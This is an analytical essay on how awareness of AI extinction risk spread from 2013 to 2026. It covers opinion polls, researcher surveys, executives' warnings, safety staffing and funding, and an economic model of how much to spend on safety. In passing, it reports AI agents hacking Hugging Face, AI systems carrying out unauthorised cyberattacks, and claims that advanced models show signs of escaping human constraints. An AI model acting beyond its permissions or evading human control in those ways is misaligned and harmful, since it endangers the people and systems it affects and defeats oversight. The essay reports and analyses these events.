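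In YouGov polls, concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race" fell between April 2023 and December 2024, then recovered. In April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). The figure fell to 43 percent that November (YouGov 2023) and to 36 percent in a survey that ended in early December 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June (YouGov 2025), and reached 45 percent at the start of April 2026 (YouGov 2026).

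| Opinion | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, Pew Research Center | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good, Gallup | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race, YouGov | – | – | 46, 43 | 36 | 37, 43 | 45 |

*Percentages of American adults. Where a year has two figures, the earlier survey comes first.*

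Most of the extinction surveys had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so differences of less than 5 or 6 points between surveys may be due to chance. The fall between April 2023 and December 2024 and the recovery by April 2026 are both larger than that, but the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is too small to be meaningful. The share of Americans worried about extinction was therefore about the same at the end of those three years, even though AI had become far more capable. Responses to Gallup's question about harm also fell after 2023 and returned almost to their old level in 2026.

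Older and broader measures give Sinick more support. Research!America (2026) has asked Americans to choose whether AI has tremendous potential to improve life or presents significant risks, such as job losses and abuse of data. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2026. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). Americans are warier of AI than they were before 2023, but most of that wariness concerns harms well short of human extinction.

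Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. News about AI over those three years seems to have persuaded many liberals but hardly any conservatives. Sinick's account, in which people become concerned as they learn more, does not predict this partisan split.

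### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning of human extinction, and other current and former employees spoke out too. Within days, several pollsters asked Americans about the danger. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, which add up to Politico's headline figure of 63 percent.

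Public First also put the same questions to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across these countries and the United States, 55 to 65 percent of people saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. On average, 12 percent thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed, so Americans were more likely than most to choose the most serious answer.

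Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that an even larger majority of Americans, 73 percent, were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival; 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned.

| Opinion | Share | Respondents | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | 1,099 adult citizens | 31 March–2 April | YouGov |
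| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June | Jain |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 2,064 adults | 13–15 September | The Express Tribune |
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Adults nationwide | Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Some of the difference between 27 and 73 percent may reflect the events of September, but much of it must come from the wording. A person who gives AI a 5 percent chance of killing everyone could reasonably be very concerned and call the risk moderate, yet would not call extinction likely. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since respondents may be judging how probable extinction is or how bad it would be. And "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of".

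Answers to such questions are not always consistent. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45 percent who worried about AI a few weeks later. The gap could be chance, but one would expect a clearly higher figure for a question that also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. In an October 2025 YouGov survey, most people thought AI would destroy humanity one day (Android Central, 2025), yet 61 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person can consistently hold both opinions, for instance by expecting terrorists to use AI, but it seems more likely that many respondents had not thought about either question before.

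Wording affects support for policies just as much. When Public First offered a choice between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for the benefits, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and only 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, found the same preference for slowing down over stopping. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely, because most believed that the United States had to develop it faster than China and hoped for medical discoveries. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according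 to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Politicians can therefore find majority support for slowing AI down, but probably not for halting it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent of respondents also supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But people can support a policy in a poll without caring much about it, and the voters in The Argument's poll had other priorities.

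### Scientists and executives

Sinick expected scientists to become concerned first. The best evidence on this comes from Katja Grace and colleagues, who have repeatedly surveyed people with papers at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would eventually have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction (352 researchers replied). The median was the same in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT (2,778 replied).

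Researchers' support for prioritizing AI safety research did rise. About half of them in 2016 wanted society to give it more priority than it had at the time, and about 70 percent did in 2023. Researchers could reasonably raise their priorities without raising their estimates of the risk, because a 5 percent risk of extinction is enough to justify a great deal of work. A poll of risk estimates alone would not have shown this change.

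Experts' answers depend on wording too. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is only one form of the first, so it cannot be more probable. The estimates are therefore rough, and researchers who answered the survey may have been more interested in the subject than those who did not.

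In 2013, Muehlhauser was writing about the risk of extinction from AI for a web forum. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

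Executives' warnings became more urgent in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) "is arriving". Common Dreams reported that he warned that humanity could lose control of AI that could improve itself, and urged the industry to depart from its "default path". He appeared to be reacting to an announcement the week before by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he believed he had used the company's AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

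Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noted that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta's work or asked governments to intervene. The post is good evidence that the people building advanced AI know about the danger, but knowing has not been enough to make them stop.

### Political leaders

Political leaders were talking about superintelligence within a year of ChatGPT's release. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak mentioned the threat after meeting the chief executives of AI companies, and President Joe Biden described an Oval Office discussion about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". The subject also came up in congressional hearings and at the United Nations Security Council.

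This attention did not last in every government. In February 2025, a month after he and President Donald Trump took office, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Sinick imagined concern passing from scientists to advisers to leaders and staying there, but voters replace leaders, and the next ones may listen to different advisers. The American public's concern about extinction was rising at about the time of Vance's speech, so his government was not simply following public opinion.

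In September 2026, Trump was still rejecting warnings about human extinction and treating AI as an economic and technological priority, according to The Express Tribune. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that he opposed a ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, on the grounds that America should lead the AI race. By November he conceded that superintelligence "may be too super". This was a real change of tone from September, but it was much weaker than the language of the 2023 statement. In early December, CityNews carried an Associated Press report that Trump had bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

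Members of Congress went further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, responded to Wang's post by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders told the Senate in the first week of December that AI should be treated as a national emergency. Concern extends beyond the left. Sanders had appeared at a September forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But a few outspoken politicians are poor evidence of what the typical legislator thinks, because the members most worried about AI are also the most likely to make speeches about it.

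In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Party journals print such claims deliberately, so the essay suggests that worrying about extinction is now acceptable among Chinese officials, though it does not establish that China's top leaders share the worry.

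### Steady growth or sudden jumps

The Pew series climbed 14 points in under eight months after ChatGPT's release, then moved by no more than 2 points in any later year. If awareness grew in step with information, the rise would have been more gradual. Political leaders also began to speak about the danger in those first months. One product that anybody could try seems to have spread concern more than the previous decade of books and papers did.

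Concern about AI has also risen without a single shock comparable to ChatGPT's release. In YouGov polls, the share of people expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025 and 47 percent in June 2025, and was still 46 percent in April 2026. People's growing experience of AI at work and online may have caused the rise.

The surge of September 2026 is clear in what executives and politicians said, but harder to find in public opinion. Most of that month's striking poll results have no earlier results to compare them with. When Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, slightly fewer than before. The increase among liberals in YouGov's polling on extinction covers three years, so it could have happened before September. The warnings may have made people think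 more about extinction without changing how they expected AI to affect their own lives.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public concern about a problem often rises suddenly and then fades in what he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are initially confident that society can fix it. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They become discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it, and another issue takes its place. Downs thought this cycle was most likely for problems that do not hurt most people day to day.

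AI risk fits that description well. Nobody suffers from human extinction until it happens, while many people find AI useful and own shares in the companies that make it. Respondents to the CBS News survey were already weighing the downsides of caution when they said the United States had to keep ahead of China. The fall in concern about extinction after 2023 also looks like the later part of Downs's cycle.

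Downs believed that problems lose the public's attention partly because they stop being exciting. Unlike environmental damage in the 1970s, AI becomes more capable every few months and keeps producing new events. In 2026 alone, AI systems carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and solved famous mathematical problems. Each new event can restart the cycle before the last one has finished. Downs also thought that an issue would receive more attention after the cycle than before it, because the institutions created at the height of concern would survive. The Pew series fits this, since it has never returned to its pre-ChatGPT level, but concern about extinction fell by ten points and had only just recovered by the spring of 2026.

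By early December 2026 the latest surge had not faded among politicians. Several bills were circulating in Congress, and a new campaign group called Irreplaceable had just begun spending more than a million dollars to demand a halt to advanced AI development. It is too early to tell whether the surge has faded among the public. After concern about extinction peaked in April 2023, it had fallen by only 3 points after seven months and by 10 points after twenty. If concern fades at the same speed this time, polls will not clearly show the decline until well into 2027.

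### The sceptics' objection

Growing concern supports Sinick's argument only if the concern is justified. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, accept that superintelligent AI could conceivably cause human extinction but consider it extremely unlikely. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Building such an economy would take a long time, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

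They also argue that governments have limited attention. Legislators who focus on extinction may neglect surveillance, disinformation and job losses, and rules that suit one danger may be wrong for another. For example, a ban on publishing the inner workings of AI models might make it harder for a rogue system to spread but also help a few companies keep a monopoly.

El Louadi (2025) makes a more hostile version of the case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that talk of extinction distracts the public from the growing power of a few technology companies and lets those companies present themselves as the only people able to keep AI safe. He also argued that current AI was narrow and that nobody had observed the sustained self-improvement on which warnings of catastrophe rely. His description of AI as narrow is hard to defend after a year in which AI solved research problems in several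 fields. His point about companies does not depend on that description, because companies can exploit a danger whether or not it is real.

Many Americans share some of this suspicion. In the Public First survey, 26 percent thought AI leaders warned of extinction to make their products seem more powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders believed their own warnings. Companies have a motive to exaggerate what their products can do, but a company that wanted only to sell AI would be taking a strange risk by telling customers and legislators that AI might kill them. The warnings have also come from people who had left the industry, such as Hinton.

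Fear of extinction shows little sign so far of crowding out the public's other worries. In YouGov's survey of April 2026, 63 percent of people were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45 percent about AI replacing jobs, but only 18 percent were very concerned about the end of the human race. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. The argument about limited attention may still hold in parliaments, because legislators' time is scarcer than the public's capacity for worry.

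The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that awareness amounts to knowledge. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* points out that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will destroy humanity. It is also unclear whether people who know more worry more. In the late 2024 survey, 49 percent of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of everyone. But when YouGov asked about extinction from any technology, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as worried as everyone else. For Sinick's purposes, the researchers' steady estimate of 5 percent is better evidence than any poll of the public, because researchers at least know how the systems work.

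### Sinick's prediction about timing

Sinick was right that concern about AI risk would spread. Few politicians discussed it in 2013, but by 2023 a prime minister, a president and the heads of the leading AI companies had all done so in public. He had thought that thirty years of discussion would make the arguments accessible to policy-makers, and this happened faster than his argument required.

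Sinick was less accurate about how awareness would rise. Concern did spread among scientists first, but the public and most politicians took notice only after a company released a popular product. He had expected scientific advisers to bring the threat to leaders, but Sunak raised it after meeting the executives who were building the technology. Concern also did not grow steadily. Public concern about extinction fell for more than a year after its first peak, and the American government that took office in 2025 was less worried than its predecessor.

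Whether leaders became concerned well before human-level AI was imminent depends on what counts as concern. If a speech is enough, they were concerned by 2023, at least three years ahead. If Sinick meant that the American president had to accept the danger, the president's remark in November 2026 that "it may be too super" meets that standard only partly and late. Meta's chief AI officer announced that same month that superintelligence had arrived. That autumn, Hinton thought Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. On his estimate, the United States, which has the leading AI companies, became seriously alarmed only when there was little time left to act.

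## Do capable people and large fortunes go to AI safety?

Sinick expected the most rational people to be the most likely to work on averting AI risk, and thought it might be enough for 10 percent or fewer of the people working on AI to do so. By 2026, many of the most capable and richest people in AI, including many who were building it, had said publicly that the technology might kill everyone.

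### How many people work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, such as studying how models work internally or testing them for dangerous abilities. The other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese listed the organisations he knew of and made an intuitive guess at the number of people working at each, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

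McAleese's estimates are probably low. He credited Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety researchers, but one reader thought it had more than 40. Another reader noticed that his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and suggested that the true total might be one and a half to two times his estimate. He also left out people who work on safety only part of the time.

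Nobody has made a matching count of the people building AI. For a rough comparison, Grace and colleagues tried to find everyone with a paper at six leading AI venues in a single year for their 2023 survey, and found about 20,000 people. McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers would be 3 percent of that number, or 6 percent if he missed half of them. Many of those 20,000 work on narrow applications that have little to do with advanced AI, while many engineers at AI companies publish nothing, so the true share could be higher or lower.

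The share looks smaller at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI had several thousand employees in 2025, and McAleese counted 25 of them in safety research and governance. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The trend in research papers is more favourable. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by main topic. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300. The category covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. It excludes work on discrimination, privacy and the reliability of narrower systems.

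This is the closest any count comes to Sinick's 10 percent, but it overstates the share of research that goes to AI safety. Much of the work on making models obey instructions or resist tampering also makes them better products, so a company would pay for it without believing in AI risk. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly. Frontier developers also keep much of their work on capability secret, so the total doesn't include it.

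The share of people in AI who work on safety may have shrunk even as the share of papers about it rose. McAleese found that the number of technical safety researchers had grown by about 21 percent a year, while one reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year.

Sinick also predicted that political leaders would give grants and prestige to people who work on safety, and Britain did so early. Its government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. McAleese counted about 75 people there, more than at any other employer, and 10 at the equivalent American body.

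### The most honoured scientists

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, for developing the methods behind modern AI. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research (Fortune, 2023). Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He has since estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years.

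LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argued that language models understood the physical world less well than a cat does. He also argued that engineers can build very capable machines with no wish to dominate others, because that wish does not come automatically with intelligence. His comparison with cats looks weaker after a year in which AI proved famous theorems, but his argument about motives does not depend on that comparison.

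Two out of three supports Sinick's view, which critics had challenged in 2013 by pointing out that most computer scientists did not care about AI risk. But Bengio's account of how he changed his mind counts against Sinick's explanation. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio writes that he minimised colleagues' warnings for a long time and "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution first. He changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT. One of the most able scientists in the field had heard the arguments for years and found ways to dismiss them, as we would expect from Stanovich's research on intelligence and bias.

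Not everyone who worries about AI works on safety. Bengio does both. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design AI without goals of its own. Hinton mainly gives talks and interviews. Demis Hassabis, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and runs Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and a co-founder of OpenAI, left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligence safely. One could count this as safety work or as AI development.

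Concern may rise with rank inside AI companies. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This is one person's impression, but it supports Sinick's idea that successful people are more aware of the danger. Senior employees direct the development of AI, however, so it does not support his idea that successful people then work mainly to avert the danger.

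### Pay, computing power and status

Companies have paid very large sums for people who can make AI more capable. In 2025 Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, according to the *New York Times*. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to roughly £145,000 a year. Few capability researchers earn close to what Deitke was offered, and safety researchers at frontier developers are also well paid. The larger pay gap is between frontier developers and other employers, which gives safety researchers a financial reason to work for the companies whose AI worries them.

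Safety researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and they compete for it with people building products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, to be used over four years. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after the two people leading it, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

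Researchers outside the companies have even fewer resources. The non-profit Globaia estimates that training one leading model cost $388 million, about thirteen times the roughly $30 million LawZero started with.

Sinick thought that some researchers would choose safety because it is easier to stand out in a small field. But Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed many AI researchers off the record, describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and thinks it discourages young people from safety work (80,000 Hours, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, 2026). The effect is weaker for technical research than for policy and journalism, partly because scientists as eminent as Hinton have warned about AI risk.

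### How fear of AI led people to build it

The founders of three leading AI companies knew about AI risk before they started, and some of them gave it as a reason for starting. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview. Legg and Hassabis had met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by MIRI under an earlier name. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale.

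Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December they and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole. Its 2018 charter promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

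Anthropic's founders left OpenAI citing concerns about its governance, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so studying them requires building such models or having access to them.

The founders argue that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, and that the outcome will depend partly on who builds it and how careful they are. They also argue that a careful company at the front can do the best safety research, set an example for its rivals and be heard by governments. Anyone who believes that somebody will build it anyway, and who trusts their own judgement, has a reason to start a company, and that reason gets stronger the more dangerous they think AI is.

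Critics reply that such companies make the first step true, because each one adds a competitor. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted a more responsible company than OpenAI. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Silva, following the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, argues that the prospect of apocalypse has driven people in these circles to try to develop superintelligence first, rather than deterring them.

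Some evidence suggests that the critics are right about speed. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but Google had not released a general chatbot to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about the danger of AGI, had done more than anyone to accelerate it by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. A defender of the founders could answer that another company would have released a chatbot soon afterwards, and nobody can test that claim.

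Some people who know the danger build AI for other reasons. Sun found that some researchers expected AI to cure all diseases and create great abundance, while others wanted a financial stake in the future before AI made their work worthless. A small minority did not care whether humans or AIs ended up in charge. She also thinks that frontier developers spent about five years talking up risk partly to attract talented people and investors. If so, spreading awareness of AI risk also helped these companies hire.

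### The 2026 dispute over staying or leaving

Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his explanation of why people with this belief keep building. He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon called this "a hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take on everyone's behalf.

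Some critics have dismissed such warnings as a way to raise AI companies' valuations. This criticism fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, though. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later.

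Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill all humans and personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He nevertheless stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best. He thought the risk from existing models was low but worried about the superintelligence that might follow once AI could improve itself.

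About two weeks before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He thought Anthropic had been partly lucky to avoid an incident as serious as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to disclose accidents and near misses and to let outsiders check whether they met minimum standards.

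David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports reported that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI that February over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT rather than extinction risk.

On 8 October, Bengio wrote an open letter to researchers who had trained under him or learned from his work, urging anyone who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he had told governments that these companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions.

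The main argument for staying at an AI company is that if careful people leave, less careful people will make the decisions. Safety researchers there can also study the company's newest models before release and may be able to delay a dangerous one. Bengio's project illustrates the difficulty of working outside these companies. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, reports critics' objection that his alternative may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast and is so expensive to match.

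The effect of leaving an AI company depends largely on the person's job there. When someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses a person who was making AI more capable, although it can try to hire another. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may become less safe, though the researcher might do as much good elsewhere. Benton could go to METR, which had published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. But outside investigators see only what companies show them, unless a law gives them more access. A safety researcher's case for leaving is strongest when managers ignore the research, and part of the disagreement between Bengio and Hubinger is about how often that happens.

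### Fortunes and elections

Philanthropists gave somewhat more than $100 million to AI safety in 2024, by rough estimates. More than half came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Meta's offer to Deitke, a single researcher, was worth about $60 million a year, roughly half of what the whole field received in donations.

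Moskovitz is an exception among the founders of the largest technology companies. In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon said that fears of an AI overlord were overhyped. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Musk has warned about AI for over a decade and gave $10 million to safety research in 2015, but he has since put far more money into xAI.

Much larger donations may follow. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, pledged in spring 2026 to spend at least $1 billion within a year. That is several times what all philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024, but less than 1 percent of the foundation's assets, which exceed $100 billion. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year, which would be about $5 billion on assets of that size. The pledge also covers medical research,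 jobs, AI's effects on children and protection against biological threats, so only part will go to the safety of AI models.

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and both companies were preparing to go public. Sun reports that there are already too few credible organisations for the money donors want to spend. If she is right, safety work will soon lack capable people more than it lacks money, and Sinick's two predictions will depend on each other.

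Wealthy people and companies have also spent heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI and favours lighter national rules, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Meta put tens of millions more into committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action (not the London polling firm Public First), which supports AI safeguards.

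Leading the Future's targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Attacking one candidate may discourage many politicians from sponsoring similar laws. The committee raised about as much in one year as philanthropists worldwide gave to AI safety in 2024. Sinick was right that wealth brings political bargaining power, but in these elections more money went to opponents of strict regulation than to supporters.

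### How much would be worth spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much a country should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts from the value that American government agencies place on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth

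1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

Annual GDP per person is about $85,000, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove a 1 percent risk. Spread over ten to twenty years, this is about 5 to 10 percent of income a year. The calculation counts only people alive today.

Jones compares this with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4 percent of GDP. He adds that 4 percent was not necessarily the right amount.

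Willingness to pay is only an upper limit, because money may not remove the whole risk. Jones's main model assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of this removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across these simulations. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them, and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was tiny or spending did little good.

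Jones's main result does not fit the reasoning behind it. By his figures, eliminating the half of the risk that can be removed is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent. The model appears to count only one year of that spending when it compares the cost with the value of people's remaining lives. If it counted all ten years, the best amount to spend on a 1 percent risk would be zero under his other assumptions.

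| Risk of extinction over ten years | Jones's recommendation | Recommendation if all ten years of spending count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |
| 20% | – | 23.2% |

*Percentages of GDP per year for ten years. The last column follows from Jones's own equation, with the cost of spending multiplied by ten.*

With this correction, spending is justified in the model once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent, the recommended spending is again 15.8 percent of GDP. People who accept senior AI researchers' stated risk estimates should therefore still favour enormous spending, while people who put the risk at 1 percent need better evidence that the money would work.

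Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate only half of the removable risk. That may be far too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, which would pay for the most promising work. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the boldness and transparency of Jones's paper but stressed the huge uncertainty about its assumptions.

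A simpler test avoids this assumption. If McAleese's 1,100 people cost $1 million each a year, including computing power, the world spends about $1.1 billion a year on safety work. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Doubling the world's spending for a year would therefore be worth it for the United States alone if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one in three million. Anyone who thinks that the risk is at least 1 percent and that safety research has any real effect should agree that the extra spending is worth it.

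Carl Shulman, whose ideas Muehlhauser used in 2013 to build the argument for hope, has reached a similar conclusion. He and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

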